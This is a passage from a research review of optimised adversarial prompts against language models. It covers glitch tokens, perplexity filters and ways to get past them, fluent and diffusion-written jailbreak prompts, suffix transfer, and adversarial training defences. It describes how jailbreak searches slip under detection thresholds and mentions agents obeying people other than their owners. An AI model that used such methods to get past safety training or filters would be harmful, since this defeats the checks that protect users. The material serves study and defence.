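They tested two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. For each type of question, they compared prompts written by people, five-token prompts found by AutoPrompt, and soft prompts of five vectors. In the larger model, the human prompts led to the right answer 29% of the time, the AutoPrompt prompts 46% and the soft prompts 58%. The AutoPrompt prompts had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts.

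The search used up to 1,000 examples of each type of question, so some of this advantage may come from prompts that favour the most common answers. One of the optimised prompts for continents contains the word "Antarctica".

Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units were active in the feed-forward part of each layer, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was between 33 and 66 for two prompts of the same kind and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could also use the activations from any layer to tell any two kinds of prompt apart.

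To find out what the units normally respond to, the researchers ran Wikipedia text through the models. Units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "noticed" and "really". Those typical of soft prompts responded to punctuation, unusual characters and bits of code. Those typical of AutoPrompt responded mostly to programming terms and symbols in the smaller model, and to many more ordinary words in the larger one, but the AutoPrompt comparison covers only four units in each model.

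These results might arise because optimised prompts full of symbols activate the units that handle code and fragments of web pages. The training data came partly from the web and included code, so the models normally use such units. Kervadec and colleagues did not rule out this explanation, which would require comparing optimised prompts with other kinds of natural text, such as actual code. They found that overlap between different kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger model.

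They also repeated the searches on untrained models with random weights, and the AutoPrompt prompts scored 0% in nearly every case. So the prompts depend on something the model learned, although an untrained model has no facts to retrieve with any prompt.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang found a similar difference in activations. At each layer, they selected the few activation values at a prompt's last token whose averages differed most between natural and optimised prompts. A simple classifier, or probe, used these values to distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. It did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from random strings, so it wasn't just detecting improbable text.

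But a difference that a probe can detect may have no effect on the output. The researchers set the most distinctive activations to zero to see how this changed the ten most probable next tokens. They expected a larger effect on optimised prompts than on natural ones. Zeroing these activations did have more effect than zeroing random ones, but in most layers it affected both kinds of prompt about equally. The first and last layers of some models were exceptions. This result is evidence against the idea that optimised prompts rely on their own mechanisms, at least as far as single activations can show.

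The researchers also tracked how the model's prediction forms by converting the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities. They compared these probabilities for each optimised prompt and its natural counterpart. In models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the probabilities started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In models without this fine-tuning, they tended to differ more at the start but also converged late.

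The model's representations of the two prompts should eventually converge, because the search selected prompts that produce similar outputs. But they converge only in the late layers, which shows that the model can represent two prompts quite differently through most of its layers and still make nearly the same prediction.

A year later, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni were also part of the team behind the deletion experiments. That team instead emphasised that optimised prompts work because of how language models process text in general. Both views can be partly right. Activations for optimised prompts clearly differ from those for natural ones, but nobody has yet shown that optimised prompts rely on mechanisms that ordinary text doesn't use.

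### Attention

A model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into its calculations for a later one. Kervadec and colleagues measured what share of the available tokens receives 90% of the attention. In the larger model, the share was 31% for human prompts and 29% for AutoPrompt ones. In the smaller model, it was 34% and 30%. Attention was slightly more concentrated for the optimised prompts.

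The effect is much larger for some suffixes, strings an attacker adds to the end of a request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that the suffixes that work on the widest range of requests also dominate the model's attention most just before it answers. Such a suffix may work partly by drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt, which a string can do even if it is meaningless.

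### Learning from scrambled instructions

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether a model can learn from optimised strings, as it should if the strings carry information in a form that models can use. They began with a natural text, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A gradient search then swapped tokens to make two models as likely as possible to reconstruct the original. The resulting strings look like a mixture of words, symbols and code.

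The first test was whether five models that had played no part in the search could answer questions about these strings. The questions were in plain English, and some of the texts were about invented things, so the models couldn't answer those questions from memory. The models answered 98% of the questions correctly from the natural text, 80% from the optimised version, and 54% from the shuffled words and exclamation marks alone. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search therefore added something useful beyond the original words, but the strings were still much harder to use than plain text.

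Duan and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The answers were always in natural language, and only the instructions differed. The table gives the average score on MixEval, a collection of question-answering tests.

| Instructions in the fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Optimised | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
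| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |

Models fine-tuned on the optimised instructions did almost as well as those fine-tuned on the natural ones. In a separate test, a judge compared responses from the two sets of models, and the models fine-tuned on optimised instructions won 49.7% of the time on average, where 50% would be a tie.

The last two rows of the table help to interpret this. Even with no instructions, the models scored fairly well, because they already had most of the relevant knowledge and could learn the style of a good response from the answers. Optimised instructions raised Gemma's score by only 2.3 points compared with no instructions. The best evidence that the models learned from the strings comes from the 70-billion-weight Llama model, where the difference was 11.7 points.

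The paper's title alludes to the work of Ilyas and colleagues on images, where the useful information was in changes too faint for people to see. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, people can see much of the useful information, because the strings still contain many words from the original text. Duan and colleagues report that the method worked much worse when they excluded those words. When they deleted tokens one at a time, the words from the original also tended to have the largest effect on the model.

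For example, with the noise removed, one string reads "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives". A person can work out what this means, and apparently so can a model. At an inner layer, the researchers saw some of the words move back towards their normal order. The representation of the whole string also became more like that of the natural text after the model had read a question about the string. These findings fit a model that picks out keywords and uses context to connect them, and they give little reason to think that the strings are a hidden language.

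Duan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on arithmetic problems and tested them on optimised versions of new problems. Their average accuracy was 31.8% after training on optimised problems and 20.6% after training on natural ones. The models may have learned patterns specific to optimised problems, or they may just have become better at ignoring noise.

### Glitch tokens

Most optimised prompts combine familiar tokens in new ways, but some tokens are themselves almost new to the model. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens while studying clusters of token embeddings in GPT models. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Given similar requests, a GPT-3 model replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user.

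They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The models had trouble repeating 374 of them. About 240 of these were mostly pieces of ordinary words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The remaining 133 or so caused stranger behaviour, and many of them seemed to come from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary was built from one collection of text and the model was trained on another, more carefully filtered one. A string could then be common enough in the first to get its own token but hardly ever appear in the second. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens in a variety of models, typically making up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

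A token that never appears in training corresponds exactly to an untrained direction. Its entry in the one-hot vectors is zero in every training example, so its row of the embedding table gets no gradient and keeps its random starting values, apart from any weight decay.

This holds only for reading the token. To produce text, the model also has an output vector uₜ for each token t, and it computes the token's score as uₜ · h, where h is the final activation. When some other token is the correct one, the gradient for uₜ is

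P(t) · h,

where P(t) is the probability that the model gives to t. This is never exactly zero, so training keeps pushing down the score of a token that never occurs. The model ends up with an input that it has not learned to interpret and an output that it has learned to avoid, which helps to explain why it can't repeat the token.

Some models use the same table for input and output embeddings. Training then changes the embedding of an unseen token because the token is still a possible output, and all unseen tokens move in similar directions. *MUTANT* (2025) uses this to find glitch tokens. The researchers added dummy tokens that never occurred in training and looked for real tokens whose embeddings had ended up close to theirs. They found far fewer when the last tenth of the vocabulary consisted of multi-word phrases than when it consisted of additional word fragments, so the number of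 glitch tokens depends partly on how developers build the vocabulary.

Glitch tokens also change attention patterns and activity in a model's middle layers, according to work on a detector called GlitchProber cited in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025). *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens, without changing the model's weights, so that the model no longer has to process the untrained embedding.

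The comparison between glitch tokens and attacks on images has limits. An attack on an image combines thousands of changes in untrained directions, each too small to notice, whereas a glitch token is a single large change that anyone reading the prompt can see. A glitch token's effect is also usually erratic, while an optimised prompt produces a particular output chosen in advance. Many glitch tokens also occur a few times in training, so their embeddings are poorly trained rather than untrained.

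Glitch tokens could still play a part in optimised prompts. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that poorly trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal, which would help to explain why it picks rare ones. They did not test this, and a search with no preference for common tokens would pick many rare ones anyway. Researchers could test the idea by running the search again without the known glitch tokens. This is feasible because a vocabulary is small enough to check token by token, as Rumbelow and Watkins did. Researchers can't exclude unfamiliar combinations of familiar tokens in the same way, because there are far too many to list.

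## How is distance from training text measured, and what happens when a search must stay close to it?

Researchers use a prompt's improbability, usually measured by perplexity, as a stand-in for its distance from training text, which can't be measured directly. They can also limit the perplexity of prompts during a search to test whether optimised prompts must be unusual to work.

### Calculating perplexity

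The perplexity of a text is the inverse of the average probability that a language model gives to its tokens. The average is a geometric mean, so for n tokens

perplexity = p(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n).

Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary average:

log perplexity = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The museum opens early" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, each given the tokens before it. Their product is one in 100,000, and the fourth root of 100,000 is about 18, so the perplexity is about 18. A model that assigned equal probability to 18 tokens at every position would have the same perplexity.

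If the last token is "tuba" instead, with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 266, because one unlikely token has a large effect in such a short text.

Perplexity also depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, point out that a rare character may take up several tokens, and that once the model has read the first, the others are easy to predict. For example, if a character with a probability of one in a million takes three tokens and the last two are almost certain, its perplexity per token is only 100. They therefore average over characters instead of tokens, which gives the character a perplexity of a million. On this scale, ordinary English has a perplexity of about 2, because a typical token is several characters long.

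### Why a long prompt can hide a strange span

Because perplexity is an average over tokens, ordinary text can mask a strange passage. Suppose a prompt contains 20 strange tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the rest has a perplexity of 20. If the rest is also 20 tokens long, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 450. If the rest is 480 tokens long, the perplexity is about 26, compared with 20 without the strange tokens.

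One remedy is to calculate perplexity for each short stretch of text, called a window, and use the highest value. If we cut this prompt into ten-token windows, at least one contains only odd tokens and has a perplexity of about 10,000, however long the prompt is. But a long ordinary prompt has many windows, and an unusual name or typing error in any of them could raise the highest value.

The window must also suit the length of the strange span. A window much longer than the span dilutes it again, and a very short one reacts to single rare words. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* avoids a fixed window by evaluating each token individually, using its neighbours as context.

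### Ordinary text with high perplexity

Many ordinary prompts are hard to predict. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, lists code, web addresses and mathematics as text with naturally high perplexity. Specialist jargon and some languages are also hard to predict because they are rare in a model's training data.

A typing error can raise a sentence's perplexity more than reversing its meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples, scored with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd", which keeps the original meaning, has 1,045.

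A useful perplexity threshold for detecting optimised prompts can be hard to find because perplexity varies so much among ordinary prompts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 inputs before and after a search added tokens to them. The search raised the average perplexity of only nine inputs and the highest perplexity within the text of only two. Perplexity varied so much among the ordinary inputs that any threshold would have produced many errors.

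### When unfamiliar data look more likely

Neither high nor low perplexity proves whether a text is foreign to the training data. For low perplexity, the best-known evidence comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gave a higher probability density to pictures of house numbers, which it had never encountered, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

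The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house-number images 2.39. This difference is per dimension, and each image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house-number image had a density about 10^990 times that of a typical photograph of the kind the model was trained on.

The whole distribution of scores for house numbers was shifted, so a few unusual pictures did not cause this. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, had the same problem. It also occurred with other pairs of datasets, such as when a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the problem does not occur in both directions.

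For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the averages and variances of the two datasets. A simple example is a set of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly every sample lies about 55 units from the centre, because there is far more space at that distance than near the centre. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10^667 times the density 55 units away. Pictures that vary less than the training data lie closer to the centre and get a higher density, even though random sampling would almost never produce them. A plain grey square can have a higher density than a photograph for the same reason.

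Nalisnick and colleagues did not test text, but a similar case is easy to construct. Hardly anyone writes prompts that repeat one word 200 times, yet such a prompt has very low perplexity because a language model soon predicts the repetition. A rule that rejects only high-perplexity prompts would accept it.

### Perplexity filters in 2023

Soon after GCG appeared in 2023, researchers tested whether perplexity could identify its prompts. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that GCG prompts had very high perplexity under GPT-2, but that a simple threshold also caught too many ordinary prompts. They trained a classifier instead, according to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024).

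In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters on five chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard list of harmful requests in plain English, so that the filter would react to strange wording rather than to the request itself. One version scored the whole prompt, and another scored windows of ten tokens.

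Both versions caught practically all the GCG prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6% on average and the windowed one 9%, with a maximum of 16% for one model. If only one prompt in 10,000 contains an optimised string, a filter that flags 9% of ordinary prompts raises about 900 false alarms for every optimised prompt it catches. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting all flagged prompts would be untenable, but that a filter could help decide which prompts need further checks.

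Jain and colleagues also added perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises. As they increased its weight, the prompts became less effective and soon worked no better than the plain requests. An attack on images would probably meet two such goals at once easily, because it can adjust thousands of continuous values. Jain and colleagues could not tell whether this difference between text and images was lasting or came from weaknesses in the search methods available at the time.

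Later searches produced much more readable prompts, so the weakness was at least partly in the earlier search methods. The Gemini report found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text.

Perplexity filters are still used against the older kind of prompt. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of safety tools, describes a filter that uses a large version of GPT-2. In testing, it detected 49 of 50 GCG-style strings and wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary prompts. The filter is intended only for English, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and other languages.

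### Searching under a limit

Filtering prompts after a search shows only whether that search happened to produce strange ones. Finding out whether prompts need to be strange requires applying the limit during the search. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, using five types of search on ten open models to find prompts that would get past the models' safety training.

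Boreiko and colleagues wanted a limit that would be the same for every model and easy to interpret. They therefore calculated perplexity with a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. Apart from adjustments for pairs that never occur, its probabilities are simple ratios of counts:

p(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs).

The filter estimates how likely one token is to follow another from counts over about a trillion tokens of text. For example, if "opens" occurs a million times and "early" follows it 2,000 times, the probability of "early" after "opens" is 0.002. When the filter rejects a prompt, anyone can look up the token pairs that caused the rejection, which is much harder with a neural network.

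They applied the bigram model to windows of eight tokens and chose a threshold that admits 99.9% of natural text. Then they adapted each search to stay below the threshold.

GCG's average success rate fell from 0.28 without the limit to 0.24 with it. The rate for a method based on random search fell from 0.89 to 0.82. The rate for a method that writes fluent text stayed at 0.13, as one would expect if its prompts were already below the threshold.

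GCG therefore kept about 86% of its success under the limit and random search 92%. They did so by finding different prompts from their usual ones. When Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG without the limit and then filtered its prompts, its success rate fell below 0.1, because most of the prompts it normally finds are too improbable to pass.

Most of the success in these tests did not require extremely improbable prompts. Unrestricted searches also find prompts that are more unnatural than they need to be. We would expect this if unreadable solutions vastly outnumber readable ones, as the counting argument suggests.

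### How strict was the limit?

The threshold was a perplexity of 38,276, which is very lenient. Guessing uniformly among the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so a window can pass even if the bigram model predicts it slightly worse than uniform guessing would.

The threshold has to be this high to admit nearly all natural text, because even a well-written prompt may contain an eight-token stretch that includes a foreign name, a formula or a typing error. It still excludes a great deal, because most pairs of randomly chosen tokens rarely occur together and the bigram model gives them probabilities far below 1 in 32,000.

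The adapted prompts had perplexities just below the threshold, such as 36,045, and still read as a jumble of words. We should expect this from a search with a fixed limit, because lowering a prompt's perplexity further brings no benefit once it is below the threshold.

A stricter limit made more difference, reducing success considerably on at least one of the ten models. With a threshold that rejected 5% of natural text, the best search succeeded less than about 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

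A prompt can have low bigram perplexity without being fluent, because a bigram model scores each token using only the one before it. For example, every pair of neighbouring words in "in the end of the world is a lot of the same time to be the first" is common, but the whole string is meaningless. A language model that uses all the preceding words can detect some of this incoherence.

The limit's effect also depends on the language. The limit rejected 68.7% of Finnish texts, so the "99.9% of natural text" figure applies only to the kind of text used to set it.

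The fluent method's success rate of 0.13 may have causes other than fluency, because the methods also differ in how they search, how they start and how much computation they use. GCG's rate is only about a third of random search's, although neither method aims for fluency. A fairer test would run the same search under progressively stricter limits, using a measure that takes the whole context into account.

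The results therefore support the claim that optimised prompts don't have to be extremely improbable. They don't show that prompts can be as natural as ordinary text and still work as well, and the work on evil twins suggests making prompts more natural often makes them less effective.

### Detecting fluent optimised prompts

Some newer search methods are designed to produce fluent prompts, which can have the same overall perplexity as ordinary ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested whether such prompts differ from ordinary text in other ways. They collected 1,012 requests with optimised endings from five search methods, including GCG. They chose 1,012 ordinary prompts whose perplexities matched those of prompts from three of the methods designed for fluency.

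This deliberately makes overall perplexity useless for telling optimised prompts from ordinary ones. In a random pair of one optimised and one ordinary prompt, the optimised prompt has the higher perplexity 46% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

Their detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it:

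Hₜ = −Σ p(v | earlier tokens) · log p(v | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Perplexity depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next, while entropy depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability. After "The capital of France is", entropy is low, whatever token follows.

The detector needs a baseline for what is normal. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before the user's message. It converts each token's entropy in the user's message into a score Zₜ, which is the difference from the system prompt's median divided by a measure of the usual spread. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

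Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

The detector raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. A single surprising word might add 6 to the total, but if the next tokens average −0.5, the total returns to zero after twelve of them. If entropy is slightly raised for 50 tokens, with an average score of 0.4, the total reaches 20. The method therefore responds to long, mild disturbances that a window might miss.

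Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared the running total with windowed perplexity on six open models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of optimised prompts flagged. The running total scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and windowed perplexity scored between 0.74 and 0.83 with the best window for each model. Flagging every prompt in this balanced set would score 0.67. The improvement was largest on Llama 2 7B, from 0.74 to 0.82, and almost zero on Vicuna 7B.

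The running total was also better than windowed perplexity at showing where the optimised text was. On Llama 2 7B, about 80% of the prompts that set off an alarm did so only inside the optimised ending, and the other 20% were ordinary prompts. For windowed perplexity, that 80% share fell to 17–46%, depending on the window's length. Windows of 20 tokens did worst, because they mixed the ending with the ordinary text before it.

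The improvement comes more from adding up small deviations than from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept a running total of the log-probabilities used for perplexity, the F1 score on Llama 2 7B was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a running total of entropy. Using single-token values instead, the scores were 0.73 for log-probabilities and 0.70 for entropy. Perplexity therefore fails on these prompts partly because it averages the log-probabilities, which do contain useful information.

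The running total lost its advantage in another test, where Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without any prompts from one search method and then tested the detector on that method. With the standard settings, the running total's average F1 score was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the best windows. These scores are lower partly because each test had far fewer optimised prompts than ordinary ones. A threshold tuned to known searches may work less well on new ones, and future searches may not leave the same trace.

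### Prompts from a generative text model

Researchers can draw prompts from a model trained on ordinary text instead of starting a search from gibberish and limiting its perplexity. Recent studies have used diffusion language models, which start from random noise or blanks and gradually refine them into text.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports that prompts generated by a diffusion language model can get past other models' safety training while having about the same perplexity as ordinary user prompts. The paper argues that these prompts depend more on patterns in the data that many models share than on the peculiarities of one model. If this is right, the prompts resemble the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found in images. But here, as elsewhere, similar perplexity is weak evidence that a prompt belongs to the training distribution.

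The remaining difference can be large. Al-Lawati and colleagues studied prompts that make a model write answers of at least 20,000 tokens. Some came from a random procedure that takes no account of language, and others from a diffusion language model. The successful random prompts consisted mostly of characters from rare scripts and typically had perplexities between 10^3 and 10^7 per character. The successful prompts from the diffusion model were in English, with perplexities between 3 and 5.

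Real user prompts had a typical perplexity of 1.9 per character, compared with 3.6 for the diffusion model's prompts. Over 200 characters, roughly the length of these prompts, that difference makes the diffusion model's text about 10^55 times less probable than real text. A filter that wrongly flagged about 1% of real prompts caught 68% of the diffusion model's prompts and all of the random ones. The English prompts contained invented words and unfinished sentences, so a better generator might produce prompts that are harder to detect.

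The source of the prompts also changed how risky the models appeared. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated the probability that a prompt from each source would lead to an extremely long answer. The table shows their estimates for four of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Random prompts | Prompts from the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |
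| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.6% | at most 0.001% |

GPT-5.4 seems about 40 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write an extremely long answer when given random prompts, but the two models are almost equally likely to do so when given English prompts. A test on gibberish can therefore overestimate one model's risk on more natural text and underestimate another's.

The estimates from English prompts don't measure the risk for real users either. Al-Lawati and colleagues sampled the prompts from a single diffusion model without specifying a type of request, so they read like generic text rather than questions people would ask. Some of the smallest estimates also depend on only a few distinct prompts, and the figures for random prompts come from one earlier run. The comparison is better evidence that the choice of prompt distribution matters than it is of any one model's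 risk.

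## Are off-distribution prompts a realistic threat?

How much off-distribution prompts matter depends on whether someone is trying to make the model fail. A string with a probability of 10^−60 among ordinary prompts will practically never turn up by accident, so on its own it hardly affects the model's reliability in ordinary use. It can still be a security problem, because an attacker can find it by search and then use it as often as they like.

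Similarly, someone who guesses a door's ten-digit code at random has a one in ten billion chance of opening it, but someone who knows the code can open it every time.

Improbability still offers some protection if it makes a string hard to find or easy to detect. To judge this, we need a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. We then have to compare the resources needed to find an optimised prompt with those needed to get the same result in other ways.

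### What attackers do in practice

There are good reasons to discount the threat from optimised strings. Gradient search requires the weights of the target model or a similar one. Perplexity filters catch nearly all of the older, unreadable strings. An attacker who can get the same result by asking in plain language has no reason to run a search.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

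Off-distribution inputs therefore cause trouble for real systems, but attackers seem to produce them by making something new rather than by using gradient-based optimisation.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore leaves out much of what an attack requires, including people's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

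Real systems also have more parts than the model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. It also doesn't respond immediately, which makes it harder for the attacker to learn from failed attempts.

Even supposedly real attacks may pose little risk. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases and found that some would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them.

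This evidence is limited because an incident report may not reveal how an attacker made an input, so gradient attacks could go unrecognised. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their data also predate GCG and mostly concern phishing and spam detectors, not language models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

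Attackers can also optimise inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that they could try random changes and keep the best. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests on language models, random search succeeded far more often than GCG. Some real attackers may therefore use optimised inputs even if none of them compute gradients.

### Why optimised prompts could still matter

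Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its gradients privately, with no limit on queries. Small research groups can also run the search for optimised prompts. One 2025 study generated 10,000 optimised suffixes for each of four models. An attacker doesn't have to repeat a successful search, because they can reuse or share the string it finds.

AI agents give attackers more ways to get off-distribution strings to a model. An agent may read web pages, emails and files that no person checks. An attacker who controls one of these can put any text in it, so the string doesn't have to look natural to a human reader.

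An optimised prompt that works could also do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because agents can act on what they read. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. The failures included agents obeying people who were not their owners. An attacker may not need an optimised prompt to exploit such an agent.

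### Do optimised prompts transfer?

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can search for a prompt on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, they reported that some of its strings worked on several other models, including commercial ones. This led people to believe that such strings were universal.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer on 13 open chat models. They ran GCG three times on each of the three groups of models that Zou and colleagues used, then measured how much the resulting strings increased the share of harmful requests that each of the 13 models answered.

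Some strings transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained these three for safety with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others.

Running the search on such models didn't help much either. Strings optimised on Llama 2 13B increased its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Strings didn't reliably transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked this kind of string in the meantime.

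Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings, not that none exist. Their averages come from three runs per group, while a persistent attacker could run many searches and keep the best result. The averages are therefore better evidence about a typical string than about the most an attacker could achieve.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied what distinguishes suffixes that transfer. For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, 10,000 in total, and tried them on the other requests too.

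Suffixes often had low success rates even on the model used to find them. In one test on Llama 3.2 1B, which paired 2,000 suffixes with each of 20 requests, 552 of the 40,000 combinations (1.4%) worked. Low rates are less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker would have about a 75% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The attempts are not independent, however, because some requests were much more vulnerable than others.

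Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one would work on the other. How far the suffix moved the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal predicted success better. Together with two other measures based on this direction, it explained 19% to 69% of the variation, depending on the model.

Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes optimised on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Transfer from Qwen to Llama was so rare that Ball and colleagues found no significant predictors of it.

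The evil twins that Melamed, McCabe and colleagues optimised on Vicuna transferred to other models much better, but they replaced harmless instructions, which those models could often recognise from the original words left in the prompts. Getting past safety training may depend more on the details of one model.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, between data-specific and model-specific prompts, in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. A prompt is data-specific if it is a likely lead-in to a harmful response in text generally. Such prompts should transfer between models, because models learn from much of the same text. A prompt is model-specific if it works far better on one model than would be expected from the text, and Hu and colleagues put most GCG strings in this category. In their test on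 five target models, prompts written by a diffusion language model transferred much better than GCG strings.

Hu and colleagues are concerned that defences prepare models for the wrong prompts. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it to respond correctly to them. Hu and colleagues claim that models trained this way can still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They support this claim with studies from 2023 and 2024, but their own experiments don't include either kind of rewording.

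One explanation for such failures is a gap in the training data. Existing methods search thoroughly for harmful variations near each training prompt, but they start from a small, fixed set of prompts that leaves out many natural ways to make the same request.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), widens the set:

1. For each of about 100 harmful responses, a diffusion language model writes 1,000 prompts that might lead to it.
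2. The researchers keep the 16 prompts that work best on the model they want to protect.
3. During training, an inner search shifts the embeddings of each prompt to make the harmful response more likely.
4. The training then adjusts the model's weights to favour a refusal despite the shift, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary conversations close to what it was.

The shifted embeddings, like those in a soft prompt, don't have to match any token. DAT therefore trains a model on fairly natural prompts and off-manifold vectors at the same time.

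The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training. The last column is the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless requests that might look harmful.

| Additional training | GCG | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Shifted embeddings, fixed prompts | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
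| Diffusion-written prompts, no shifts | 20% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

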